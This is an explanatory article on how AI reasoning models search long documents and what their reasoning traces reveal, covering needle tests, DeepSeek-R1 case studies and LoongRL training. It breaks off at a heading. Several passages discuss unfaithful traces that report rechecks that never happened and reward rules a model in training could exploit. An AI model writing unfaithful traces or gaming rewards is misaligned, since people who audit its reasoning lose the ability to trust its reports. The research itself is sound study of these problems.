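# What reasoning traces show about how AI models search long documents

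## Long-document search and the text a model writes while doing it

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, computing each token from the text so far. A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The document, the question and the model's own output must all fit inside its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can work with at once. Some models now have windows of a million tokens, enough for several novels, and people use them to find information in contracts, incident reports and years of records.

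A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for this text, all of which take up room in the context window. On a search task, the trace often reads like working notes, with a plan, a pass through the sections, a list of matches and a final recheck. Researchers who experiment on these traces want to know how accurately they describe what the model did and how much they affect the answer.

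### Kinds of search task

The least demanding test of long-document search asks a model to find a single planted fact, such as a sentence about where the spare motor-room key hangs, inserted into a two-thousand-entry maintenance log for a hospital's lifts. This is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which the developer Greg Kamradt made popular in 2023. Kamradt put a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park at varying depths in a collection of Paul Graham's essays, asked GPT-4 Turbo to find it, and used GPT-4 to grade the replies. The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well* reported that recall fell once the text passed 73,000 tokens, and that it was weak when the sentence was between 7% and 50% of the way through. The model found a sentence at the very start whatever the length of the text. Kamradt's chart, *LLM Context Length Testing*, shows 100% in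 most cells and anywhere from 0% to 85% in the rest.

That result is outdated, since models now typically do well on the test. Chroma, a company that makes a database for AI applications, points out that the test measures only lexical retrieval, because the question shares words with the needle and matching them is enough to find it. Performance drops significantly in variants where the question and the needle share no words.

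Asking for several facts, such as the names of all four engineers who certified Lift C, is harder, if only because missing one makes the answer wrong. When each fact points to the next, the model must also find them in order. Entry 212 refers to a work order, the work order names a contractor, and the contractor's entry has the date. Nothing in the question identifies the contractor's entry, so the model needs the contractor's name before it can find the date.

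Another kind of search is for one of several near-identical items, which the model has to identify by position because the wording doesn't distinguish them. For example, a log might have nine entries headed "door sensor replaced" when the question is about the fourth. A common test of this kind is MRCR (Multi-Round Co-reference Resolution). Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) describes OpenAI's version, in which the model gets a long artificial conversation where a user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about tapirs. The model then has to reproduce one particular poem from the series.

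Aggregation is the most demanding of the five. It covers questions such as how many entries record a failed brake test or which fault is the most frequent. Any line may change the total, so the model can't skip any, and misreading a single line can make the total wrong.

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, drew up a similar ranking of skills by complexity and measured performance on each. They scattered small labelled questions through unrelated documents, then asked for combinations of the answers. A mid-sized open reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-thinking-2507, scored 74% on plain retrieval and 42% when the document also contained distractors (text that resembles the target). It scored 47% when it had to combine information from several places and 32% when the question depended on logical relations between them. It scored 60%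 on multi-step calculation, which they had ranked as the most complex skill, so the ranking reflects what each task involves and not necessarily how hard a model finds it.

Another weakness of planted material is that it may stand out from the text around it. For *WILDTRACE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 214 existing documents and planted nothing in them. The documents are technical incident reports and lesser-known fiction, most of them between tens of thousands and a million tokens long. The researchers first looked for conclusions that rest on passages far apart, then wrote questions about them. They discarded questions that a model could answer without the document or from one passage alone, which left 481. One question, about a novel of about 950,000 tokens, asks the model to compare two episodes in which missing communication makes an innocent person look guilty. The evidence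 for one episode is about 9% of the way through the novel, and the evidence for the other is past 80%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.7 out of 100 on this question. GPT-5.1 recovered part of one story but missed most of the other, and scored 45.7.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 18 systems over the whole set, with 75.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (72.6%) and GPT-5.5 (71.0%). Scores depended heavily on what the model had to do with the evidence. The systems averaged 70% on questions where scattered conditions jointly identify one thing, 61% on comparisons, and 49% on questions about what would have happened otherwise. Length also mattered, but scores did not fall steadily as documents grew. On the what-if questions, the six best systems scored 82% on documents under 128,000 tokens and 62% on documents near a million, but their lowest score, 44%, was at a length in between. Each length had only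 eight to fourteen of these questions.

Three other models graded the answers, and their marks correlated at about 0.85 with those of two experts on a sample of 60 answers. The 18 systems don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or other recent releases, so 75% probably understates how well the best models do now. The marks cover only the answers, so two systems with the same mark may have written quite different traces.

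### What the model has in front of it

When a model writes "going through section 3," its computation differs from the process those words suggest, in which a reader looks only at that section.

Before the model writes anything, it processes the entire document and stores, for every token, sets of numbers of two kinds: keys, which serve for matching, and values, which carry content. To produce the next output token, each attention head (a component of the network; large models have hundreds or thousands of them) computes a query from the current position and compares it with the key of every earlier token. That gives a matching score s for each of the t tokens so far. The head turns the scores into weights,

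a_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_t)),

which add up to one, and passes on the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Later layers do the same with the results, and the last one yields a probability for every possible next token. The model adds one token to the text, and the whole procedure runs again with t + 1 tokens.

The model has already processed every section before it writes the first word of the trace, so when it writes "Section 3", sections 1 and 9 are just as available to it. But once "Section 3" is in the text, it affects the queries at the following tokens, and these may put more weight on section 3 than they otherwise would. Researchers have measured whether this happens during counting tasks.

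In some newer designs, a distant line is available only through some of the model's layers or in less detail. Chen and colleagues list models in which many layers cover only nearby text, and models that keep earlier text in compressed form.

A small share of attention heads, typically under 5% according to *DySCO* (2026), does most of the literal copying from document to output. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced these retrieval heads and found that a model could still find the needle when random other heads were switched off. Researchers usually detect retrieval heads by counting how often a head's largest attention weight falls on the same needle token that the model is writing, as *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) objects that this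 count can miss heads that find a passage by its meaning.

### Three questions about one trace

Suppose the question about the lift log is how many lifts failed their brake test in 2024, and the model writes this (the example is invented):

> 1. I need every lift that failed its 2024 brake test, so I'll go through the log section by section.
> 2. In section 1, Lift A passed and Lift C failed. That's one.
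> 3. Section 2 has only door repairs.
> 4. In section 3, Lifts F and H failed. That makes three.
> 5. Let me recheck section 2. It has no brake tests, so the answer is 3.

Reading the trace is enough to identify the strategy it displays. The trace contains a plan, a scan in document order, a list of matches one by one with a running total, and a recheck. This describes only the text of the trace, and the description would be just as correct if the log had no section 2.

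To test whether a model's answer depends on its trace, a researcher has to intervene. One way is to change "three" in line 4 to "four", let the model continue from there, and see whether it answers 4. Another is to run the model in non-thinking mode, with no trace. A model might answer 3 without a trace but 4 after the edit, which would mean that the trace affects the answer when present but isn't necessary for getting it right. If the model still answers 3 after the edit, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have counted again from the document or the running total may never have affected the answer.

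A trace is *faithful* if it correctly reports the process that produced the answer. Line 5 reports a recheck, but no recheck took place if nothing in the computation at that point drew on section 2. Or suppose the log ends with an annual summary that gives three brake failures, and the model took its number from there. The trace would then be unfaithful even if every statement about Lifts A to H were true. Researchers test for such cases by adding something like this summary that could influence the answer, then checking whether the trace mentions it.

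Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The total in line 4 might determine the answer even if the recheck in line 5 is a stock phrase with no actual checking behind it. A trace might also accurately describe a computation that would have reached the same result without any written text.

### Raw traces and summaries

Researchers can investigate more of these questions when they run the model themselves. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, they can read the raw trace token by token, edit it, and record the internal states behind it. Much of the experimental work uses DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 family for that reason. OpenAI also has open-weight models, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes the separate channel that contains their raw reasoning text.

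OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens of the models it runs on its own servers, though it reports how many there were and supplies a summary on request. Anthropic used to show more. According to *Extended thinking*, part of Amazon's cloud documentation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returns its full thinking, while customers using Claude 4 models have to ask their account team for it. Under the current terms in Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model summarizes it, and Claude Fable 5.2 and other recent models omit even the summary unless the customer asks for it. The customer pays for the full number of thinking tokens whether or not the summary is included.

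This is a serious loss for search traces. A summary of the lift trace might read "checked each section and found three failures". Without the list, readers can't notice that the model counted one lift twice. The raw text may also have included a recheck that the summary omits. Customers can't make the edit from "three" to "four" either, because Anthropic requires them to return the thinking blocks unchanged, and text they write into an empty block has no effect.

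### Turning traces into data

Researchers code reasoning traces much as social scientists code interviews. They split each trace into spans, label every span, and count the labels. This lets them describe a thousand traces more specifically than by saying they look methodical.

In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) labelled models' reasoning sentence by sentence. They adapted their labels from Alan Schoenfeld's studies of people who thought aloud while solving mathematics problems. Schoenfeld divided the sessions into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying, and later added monitoring. Li and colleagues added an eighth label for giving the answer. They collected 410,991 sentences from 15 models working on 100 olympiad-level problems, and people labelled 7,067 of them. GPT-5's labels matched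 the human labels 86.3% of the time (a kappa of 0.83, which corrects for chance agreement), so the team used it to label the full set.

By this count, DeepSeek-R1 spent 36% of its tokens on implementing, 31% on analysing, 10% on verifying and 9% on exploring. For OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, only the final answers were visible, and exploring made up less than 1% of those, so coding the visible text alone would suggest that these models hardly explore. The shares also vary by task. Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode spent 11% of its tokens on verifying for the olympiad problems and 56% for grade-school ones, so figures from mathematics are a poor guide to how much checking a search trace will contain. It is also unclear how the labels would apply to a search trace, since a line like "Section 3: Lift F failed" could count as reading or as implementing.

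A fixed set of labels also captures only what its designers thought of. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, therefore had a model propose the labels. In their method, LOT (LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy), a labelling model compares two models' traces on the same question and describes the differences. It then marks those features in further traces, and a simple classifier uses the marks to predict which model wrote each trace. Where the classifier fails, the labelling model proposes more features. On 24,444 traces from 12 open models, the method was right 80–100% of the time for pairs that differed substantially in size, family or specialisation, where guessing would give 50%. It found habits that no standard list contains, such as "visualising" a molecule by writing out its structural formula. However, each comparison produces its own labels, which makes results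 hard to compare across studies.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *REASONINGLENS*, cut traces at words like "wait", "but" and "alternatively". Their software groups the pieces into larger spans and labels each by strategy (breaking the problem up, backtracking, validating), then labels the steps inside a span by what they do, such as fetching a fact or asserting an interim result. Five models tested as labellers matched the reference type for 71–80% of the larger spans in 130 test traces. GPT-5.4 drafted the reference labels and people reviewed them, so the score partly measures agreement with GPT-5.4. Cutting at such words suits traces that keep changing direction, but a scan that lists sixty entries without using any of them would come out as one long piece.

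Reliable labels let a researcher measure how often a plan appears, whether rechecks come before or after the total, and how traces differ between models. The labels can also show what correlates with correct answers. In the mathematics traces of Li and colleagues, a large share of exploring correlated with wrong answers, but a hard problem could well cause both.

A trace can look good even when the answer is wrong. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) coded 192,000 traces from 18 models for 28 elements of reasoning and compared them with 1,346 records of people thinking aloud. The models' incorrect traces stayed highly coherent, whereas people's accounts became incoherent when they went wrong.

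Models used to label agent runs can also rely heavily on the written reasoning. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 could find the step at which each of 311 agent runs went wrong. Their accuracy was 56–59%, and it fell by 42 to 46 percentage points when the researchers removed the reasoning text. Judges that depend this much on the reasoning are poorly equipped to notice when it is wrong about what happened.

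*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tests most directly what people can learn from reading a trace. The researchers took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on simple arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the deleted one. They then showed 80 people the traces with four candidate sentences marked for each question, and asked which deletion had changed the later sentence's meaning. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time.

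One of their examples suggests why. The sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" rather than on the earlier sentence that states the distance. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model went on to something else. A sentence can evidently matter because it makes a certain kind of sentence likely to come next, and a reader who follows the information will miss that. The test measured effects on the next sentence, though, not on the final answer, and it used problems that the models always solved. In a search trace, where one line holds the total that the next line adds to, the dependencies may be easier to see.

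## One planted fact in 120,000 tokens: DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. It was the first large reasoning model with openly readable traces. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanovic, Patel and colleagues, 2026; first released in April 2025) studies those traces on tasks from arithmetic to moral dilemmas. It includes one of the earliest looks at what a reasoning model writes while it searches a long text.

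For the needle test, GPT-4o invented 100 facts about "the user", such as what the user believes about snooze buttons. Each fact went into its own context of 120,000 tokens, at a random point between 10% and 50% of the way through, and R1 was asked about it. R1 got 95 of the 100 right. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which isn't a reasoning model, got all of them. That difference is small for a test of this size. If the two models were equally reliable, all five failures would fall on the same model about 6% of the time. Models have since reached near-perfect scores on tests of this kind, as Chroma's *Context Rot* notes, so R1's score is mainly of historical interest, and its traces are more informative.

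The haystacks consist of documents from CHASE-QA, a benchmark built without human writers (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025, *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*). GPT-4o generated scenarios in which someone needs information from a collection of documents, such as a graduate student in New York looking up the laws on renting, and then wrote the documents. A remark about snooze buttons has little in common with such text, and most of its words also appear in the question, so word matching is enough to find it here too.

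### The snooze-button trace

One haystack contains the sentence "The user thinks the snooze button was invented to test human willpower." The question is why the user thinks so. R1 begins its trace by restating the question and writing that it will look at the context provided. In the next sentence, it quotes the planted sentence word for word. It places the sentence in Document 8, gives its title as "Medication Options and Potential Side Effects for Chronic Conditions", and writes that the sentence seems out of place in a text about treatments for lung disease. Later it interprets the planted sentence and answers that the user "humorously" holds this view.

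This text contains hardly any search. R1 doesn't mention Documents 1 to 7 or consider another passage before it produces the quotation. Its visible strategy is to quote the passage, give its location and comment on it.

Anyone with the full input can check most of what R1 wrote. They can confirm the quotation with a text search and check the document number and title against the heading above it. Deciding whether the sentence is out of place takes judgement, but is easy here. The word "humorously" is R1's interpretation, since nothing in the planted sentence marks it as a joke. Reading the input can't confirm the statement "Let's start by looking at the context", because it describes something R1 does rather than something in the document.

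The document number R1 gave, Document 8, seems too low for where the fact was planted. Every needle is at least 12,000 tokens into its haystack. In CHASE-QA, the documents for one question total about 6,000 tokens, and another of R1's traces cites a Document 11 in such a set, which suggests documents of roughly 550 tokens or less. If the haystack numbered documents of that size from 1, Document 8 would end before token 5,000. The numbering may have restarted with each set, these documents may have been unusually long, or R1 may have given the wrong number. The published example omits nearly all of the haystack, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. A wrong number wouldn't have lowered the score, because the test only measured whether R1 retrieved the fact.

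The quotation is good evidence that R1 found the planted fact. The question already supplies most of the sentence, so only the last four words, "to test human willpower", count as evidence. GPT-4o made this belief up, and R1 is very unlikely to have guessed the exact wording.

The trace doesn't show how R1 found the sentence. Attention heads may have copied it as R1 wrote the quotation, as retrieval heads do, or R1 may have picked it out earlier, while processing the question, before the trace began. The trace would look the same either way. The document number can't have helped R1 find the sentence, because R1 wrote the number after the quotation and a token can only influence the tokens that follow it.

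The trace also doesn't show that R1 needed to write out its reasoning, and the researchers didn't test this by removing or editing the trace. Gemini 1.5 Pro's perfect score at least shows that the task doesn't require one.

### Traces that break down

Some of R1's failures are obvious. In another haystack, the planted fact is that the user is convinced WiFi strength determines their mood the most. R1 begins to restate the question, breaks off, and switches to Chinese. It then writes an introduction to the singleton pattern, a way of organising Java programs, with headings and a numbered list. The output stops before the trace is finished, and R1 never gives an answer. Marjanovic and colleagues describe this as R1 getting "overwhelmed" by the large context, but don't say how often it happened. They suggest that such text may be memorised training data or a drift in language.

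This kind of failure does little harm to someone who relies on the trace, because even a crude filter would catch it. Incorrect but coherent traces are more dangerous, and Li, Kargupta and colleagues found that incorrect traces usually stay coherent.

The same breakdown occurred when R1 had to remember something it had written itself. The researchers wanted to know whether R1 could still recall the beginning of a long trace at the end. Asking for 30,000 words of text didn't work, because R1 wrote that that length wasn't feasible and planned a shorter answer. Instead, they asked it to state a random historical fact, solve ten problems from the AIME (an American mathematics competition for school students), and then restate the fact. In one successful run, R1 chose the Battle of the Alamo and named it again after a trace of nearly 30,000 tokens.

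In 30% of the 50 runs, R1 skipped the instruction to state a fact first. In the other 35 or so, it recalled the fact nearly 85% of the time and failed about five times. In one of these failures, R1 had chosen a fact about the Louisiana Purchase. It got through the first mathematics problem, then began to produce what look like posts from a homework forum, with usernames, dates and "Hope I helped!"

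Even the 85% may be too high. R1 chose facts that it already knew, and a model asked for a random event of the 1830s may well choose the Alamo every time. In some of the correct restatements, R1 could have been choosing the same fact again instead of remembering its first choice. Using an invented fact, as the needle test did, would have ruled this out.

### Answers with a part missing

R1 did much worse when the answer was spread over several documents. Marjanovic and colleagues gave it 200 questions from CHASE-QA, a benchmark where each answer consists of several points. To build the benchmark, Patel and colleagues had GPT-4o assign these points to different documents and add distractors that answer similar questions. For a question about how to refuse a rent increase, a distractor might explain how to raise the rent on a sublet apartment. GPT-4o-mini checked that the distractors were irrelevant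 and that the documents covered every point of the answer.

R1 answered 36% of the questions correctly, compared with 15% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, and 58% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The gap between R1 and V3 suggests that training for reasoning helps with this task. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the written trace, because the models also differ in training.

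The low score is partly due to strict grading. An answer counts as correct only if it contains every point and nothing that belongs to another question. If a model finds each point 80% of the time, and its misses are independent, it will get all four points of a four-point answer only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. GPT-4o does the grading, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human judges on 91 of 100 answers by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Length also lowers scores. When Patel and colleagues added irrelevant documents to 100 of the questions, all four models they tested did worse. But length can't be the main reason for the low score, since these documents are about a twentieth as long as a needle haystack.

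Many of R1's errors were incomplete answers. One question was how a corporate board can initiate a public offering of the company's shares. R1's reasoning covers a rule in Document 11 about information for shareholders, but treats its relevance as uncertain because the rule concerns actions like mergers. Its final list includes a three-fourths majority of the board (Document 8), 60% of the shareholder vote (Document 5) and a financial audit (Document 9). The answer counts as wrong because it omits the prospectus for investors, which the documents also require.

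This trace is in some respects easier to audit than the snooze-button one because it gives a document number for each item. A reader could confirm every item in a few minutes and still not notice that the answer is wrong, because the trace doesn't mention the missing prospectus. To find it, the reader would have to read the documents that R1 didn't cite. Quotations and locations let a reader check that what the model found is real, but not whether it found everything.

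*NeedleBench* describes a related fault, "under-thinking", on tasks where relevant information is dense. Models stop reasoning too early, even though more of the information they need is available. R1 and OpenAI's o3 both did poorly on these tasks.

R1 sometimes had the reverse problem with code. In CHASE-Code, a model gets, on average, about 17,000 tokens of Python functions and has to write a new function that meets a description. At least four of the given functions are useful for this, and 100 others are padding. On 100 of these problems, R1 scored 38%, V3 22% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42%.

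In one failed attempt, R1 finds an existing function that seems to do part of the job, then notices that another function returns only final results, while the task requires the error at each step. It proposes computing the error once, objects that this isn't what the task requires, and proposes it again in the same words. The trace repeats this cycle in what looks like an endless loop. R1 had already found the relevant functions by then, so the search had not failed.

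### When there is nothing to quote

R1 also wrote at length when the text didn't contain the answer. Marjanovic and colleagues paired each of 100 general-knowledge questions with a correct, false or irrelevant passage. R1's reasoning and responses were both much longer when the passage was irrelevant. All of the passages were short, so having more text to search can't explain the extra length.

When the question is where to cross the Arctic Circle in Norway, the irrelevant passage is about fjords, Vikings and festivals. In its trace, R1 gives the usual place as near the Saltfjellet mountains, notes that the passage doesn't mention this, and goes back and forth over whether to give that answer before settling on what it calls "the common answer". The trace attributes the answer to R1's own knowledge, which is useful to a reader, but the experiment didn't test whether that attribution was correct.

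When the prompt allowed "I don't know" as a reply, R1 gave it for 94% of the irrelevant passages. V3, which replied without a reasoning trace, did so for 93%. Reasoning seems to have made almost no difference to whether the model noticed that the answer was missing. A reader can easily check the claim "the text doesn't mention it" against a single paragraph, but in a 120,000-token document it is the hardest statement in a trace to check, because no quotation can verify it.

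The false passages led to different traces. One puts the Arctic Circle at Oslo. R1 points out that Oslo is much too far south, concludes that the passage may be wrong, and answers "Oslo" anyway because the question is based on the passage. Someone who saw only the answer would think R1 had been fooled. Across the 100 false passages, R1 and V3 each gave the false answer 78% of the time.

Much of the length of R1's traces comes from re-examining earlier points. The researchers divided 400 traces into stages: a definition of the problem, a first pass that reaches an interim answer, some number of cycles that reconsider it, and a final decision. They call it *rumination* when R1 keeps returning to a point it has already examined, and they measure it by how often the same five-word sequences recur. R1 may express confidence in a result and then immediately reconsider it, so the researchers doubt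 that its remarks about confidence reflect any real monitoring of its progress.

The researchers' mathematics experiments give some idea of what this rechecking does. On grade-school problems, R1 wrote 1,388 tokens on average, and the researchers could cut that nearly in half without much loss of accuracy. Rechecking can also lead to a wrong answer. In one multiplication of two nine-digit numbers, R1 reached the correct product, failed to confirm it, and answered with a number three digits too long. The researchers didn't run these experiments on search tasks, where a second look at the document might turn up an item that the first pass missed.

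Not all reasoning models write this way, either. For the journal version, Marjanovic and colleagues added mathematics traces from two newer open models. Qwen3-235B's traces had the same stages as R1's and the same interjections of "Wait" and "Hmm". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote much shorter traces without the cycles of rechecking, even on the same problem. A recheck may therefore reflect how a model tends to write more than doubt about the result.

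## Training that produces a search procedure: hidden-question chains and page-by-page scans

The way a model appears to search a document comes largely from its training. Researchers have trained models to search long documents by two main methods. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes several attempts at a question, a program scores them, and training makes the text of the better attempts more likely. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example traces written by another model or a program. Both methods can produce traces that read like an orderly search. The order may have developed during reinforcement learning because it helped the model get answers right, or the model may have learned it from fine-tuning examples that someone designed that way.

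### A question hidden in its own document

*LoongRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning led two models to search methodically, although nobody had given them examples of such a search. The models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, aren't reasoning models.

The training data start from multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one document. Wang and colleagues took 277,000 of these from three public collections and had a larger model try each one eight times. They kept the 72,000 that the model got right on some attempts but not all. They then added documents from the discarded questions to each question's own documents until the text was about 16,000 tokens long.

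Then they hid the question. Their method, KeyChain, scatters pairs of random identifiers through the text. The first identifier in a pair is a key, and the second is the key to look up next. One chain of pairs ends in the real question, while others end in decoy questions taken from elsewhere in the collection. The real identifiers have 32 characters. In this invented example they have four, and there is one decoy chain:

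> Document 3: … {"7f3a": "c21e"} …
>
> Document 8: … {"e5d0": "4a77"} …
>
> Document 12: … {"09bd": "In which town was the engineer who certified Lift C born?"} …
>
> Document 17: … {"4a77": "b830"} …
>
> Document 26: … {"c21e": "09bd"} …
>
> Document 31: … {"b830": "Which firm painted the east stairwell?"} …

The model must start from 7f3a, find the right question and answer it. Document 3 leads from 7f3a to c21e, Document 26 leads from c21e to 09bd, and Document 12 has the question under 09bd. To answer it, the model must find the engineer's name in one document and the birthplace in another. A single pass from front to back isn't enough, because the question in Document 12 comes before the link to it in Document 26. The identifiers are also meaningless, so a model can't guess the next one from general knowledge.

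A model may be able to skip the chains, though, by looking for questions in curly brackets and answering the one that the documents cover. The method doesn't require the text to include the supporting documents for a decoy question, so in many examples the real question may be the only answerable one. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence that the model followed the chain than it seems.

KeyChain questions made up 7,500 of the roughly 21,000 training examples. The rest were 7,500 ordinary multi-hop questions padded to a similar length, 1,024 needle-type retrieval tasks, and 5,000 short mathematics problems. The KeyChain questions were too hard for the smaller model at first, so its training began with the other examples. In the last stage, both models trained only on examples they didn't yet get right on all eight attempts.

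### A reward for the answer alone

The reward depends only on the final answer, which the model has to put in a marked box. It is 1 if either the model's answer or the reference answer contains the other, and 0 otherwise. For example, "Leeds, England" earns 1 when the reference is "Leeds", and vice versa. Wang and colleagues call this rule two-way substring exact match. They preferred it to having another model judge the answers, which takes more computation and which a model in training can learn to exploit.

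The rule has its own loopholes. "Leeds, Bradford or Hull" and the single letter "e" would also earn 1. The answers in the published examples are ordinary, so there is no sign that the models learned these tricks.

To turn rewards into training, Wang and colleagues used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts each question eight times, and each attempt gets an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

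A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_8)) / std(r_1, …, r_8)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose two of the eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If six attempts are correct, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73. A correct attempt therefore has a larger advantage when successes are rare. If all eight attempts have the same result, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, so questions it always or never solves are of little use.

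Training then raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. To keep the changes small, the formula caps the credit the model gets for changing the probability of any one token in a single update, and a small penalty helps keep the model close to the original.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a successful attempt contains a sensible plan, an irrelevant quotation and a pointless recheck, training reinforces all three. Over thousands of questions, the parts that help should appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so training should reinforce them more than it discourages them. Harmless padding can also survive. The training prompt includes an instruction to reason before answering, but none to plan or recheck.

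*LongRLVR* (2026) argues that rewarding only the answer teaches a model poorly to find evidence. It treats the task as two steps, selecting passages and then answering from them, and proves that the training signal for the selection step can vanish. For example, if an answer needs three passages, and a model selects each of them independently in one attempt out of ten, it selects all three only once in a thousand attempts. Selecting one of the right passages therefore almost never leads to a reward. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing questions that a model could sometimes answer and by starting the smaller model on easier ones.

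### Plan, retrieve, reason, recheck

According to Wang and colleagues, models trained with KeyChain start with a plan that breaks the question into parts. They then retrieve the information for each part, reason about it, and recheck uncertain findings. A comparison model, trained on ordinary multi-hop questions, mixed retrieval with reasoning and often skipped the plan.

They illustrate this with pairs of traces. In one pair, the question is which celestial body was the primary destination of the space missions Gary L. Bennett worked on. The KeyChain model writes that it has to identify the missions and then find their destination. It quotes a passage that names Voyager, Galileo and Ulysses, and another that describes Ulysses as a probe meant to orbit the Sun. From this it concludes that the answer is the Sun.

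The model then rechecks its answer. It writes that it should look at the other two missions for completeness, but the first passages it quotes are about Viking, Cassini-Huygens and the Mars Polar Lander, which aren't among Bennett's missions. It then says, without quoting anything, that Voyager's destination was the outer planets and Galileo's was Jupiter. Both conflict with its answer, but it keeps the answer because the text clearly states the destination of Ulysses.

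The comparison model answers "Jupiter", which counts as wrong. Wang and colleagues label its trace as lacking a systematic breakdown of the question, but it is arguably the more systematic of the two traces. The model names the three missions and takes them one at a time, supporting each with a relevant quotation. It goes wrong at the end, when it has to choose one destination from several and describes Jupiter as the destination of both Galileo and Ulysses. The error is partly due to the question, which implies that all the missions had the same destination.

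The second pair shows a clearer difference. The task is to list every variable with the value 92018 in a text where lines such as "VAR PBDME = VAR SGMLJ" are scattered among filler sentences. The KeyChain model quotes ten assignments one by one, including five from an unrelated chain with a different value, and returns the five correct names. The comparison model writes a short paragraph without listing the assignments, misses one variable and includes one from the unrelated chain. Going through the assignments probably helped the KeyChain model, but its trace has hardly any plan, and it repeats its list at the end without rechecking the text.

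### How much the training improved the answers

Wang and colleagues tested the models on five sets of questions about long texts. The 7B model's average rose from 48.9 to 72.4, a gain of 23.5 points, and the 14B model's rose from 53.1 to 74.2, a gain of 21.1. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, scored 74.9 on the same tests. To find out how much KeyChain contributed, they trained another 7B model with the same amount of ordinary multi-hop data in its place:

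| Test | 7B model before training | Trained without KeyChain | Trained with KeyChain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 69.5 | 80.3 | 83.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 50.5 | 84.7 | 91.1 |
| MuSiQue | 34.0 | 58.5 | 65.6 |
| NarrativeQA | 44.5 | 53.0 | 58.4 |
| QASPER | 46.0 | 54.5 | 63.6 |
| Average | 48.9 | 66.2 | 72.4 |

Training without KeyChain accounts for 17.3 of the 23.5 points. KeyChain adds the other 6.2 and helps on every test. The 7B model gained an average of 29 points on the first three tests, which come from the same collections as the training questions, and 16 points on the other two. The 16-point gain is still large, and it is a better guide to how the model would do on unfamiliar questions.

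The choice of reward mattered about as much as KeyChain did. With the same data, the 7B model averaged 65.2 when DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers, 69.2 when the answer had to match the reference exactly, and 72.4 under the substring rule. The substring rule beat exact matching on NarrativeQA and QASPER, and the two rules gave nearly the same scores on the other three tests.

The improvement carried over to texts much longer than the 16,000 tokens used in training. On RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval tasks, the 7B model's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 69.4 to 76.8, and the 14B model's from 73.6 to 79.9. For models that reason first, Wang and colleagues removed the end of the prompt, which asks for an immediate answer, so the prompts differed slightly. On NarrativeQA questions with 32,000 to 64,000 tokens of text, the 7B model gained 14.8 points and the 14B model gained 16.0. On a needle-in-a-haystack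 test, the 7B model found the planted fact at every length and depth tested, which it hadn't done before training.

The trained 7B model still did worse on longer texts. Its RULER score was 93.4 at 16,000 tokens and nearly 17 points lower at 128,000. On LongBench v2, a harder benchmark with texts of up to 128,000 tokens, training raised its overall score only from 31.2 to 36.2. Its score on questions about several documents, which seem closest to the training data, fell slightly, from 23.2 to 21.6.

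### A pattern shown in examples

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains, including those on longer texts, largely to the plan-retrieve-reason-recheck pattern. They illustrate the pattern with selected traces but don't count how many traces include a plan or a recheck, with or without KeyChain. They found that responses grew steadily longer during training, but planning, quotation or repetition could each explain that.

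Without a count, the pattern might appear in nearly every trace or only in some of the best ones. It is also unclear whether traces with the pattern are more often correct. Both models in each pair had already been through reinforcement learning, so the examples don't show how the original models wrote. The original models may sometimes have made plans already, in which case training only made an existing behavior more common. *RecaLLM* (2026) nevertheless describes such patterns as a result of the training.

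Even counting how often the pattern appears would not show whether it caused the gains. Training might have made the models better at matching and combining passages and also made their traces more orderly, without the orderliness contributing to the improvement. Removing the plans or rechecks from the traces would test this.

### Counting search behaviours during training

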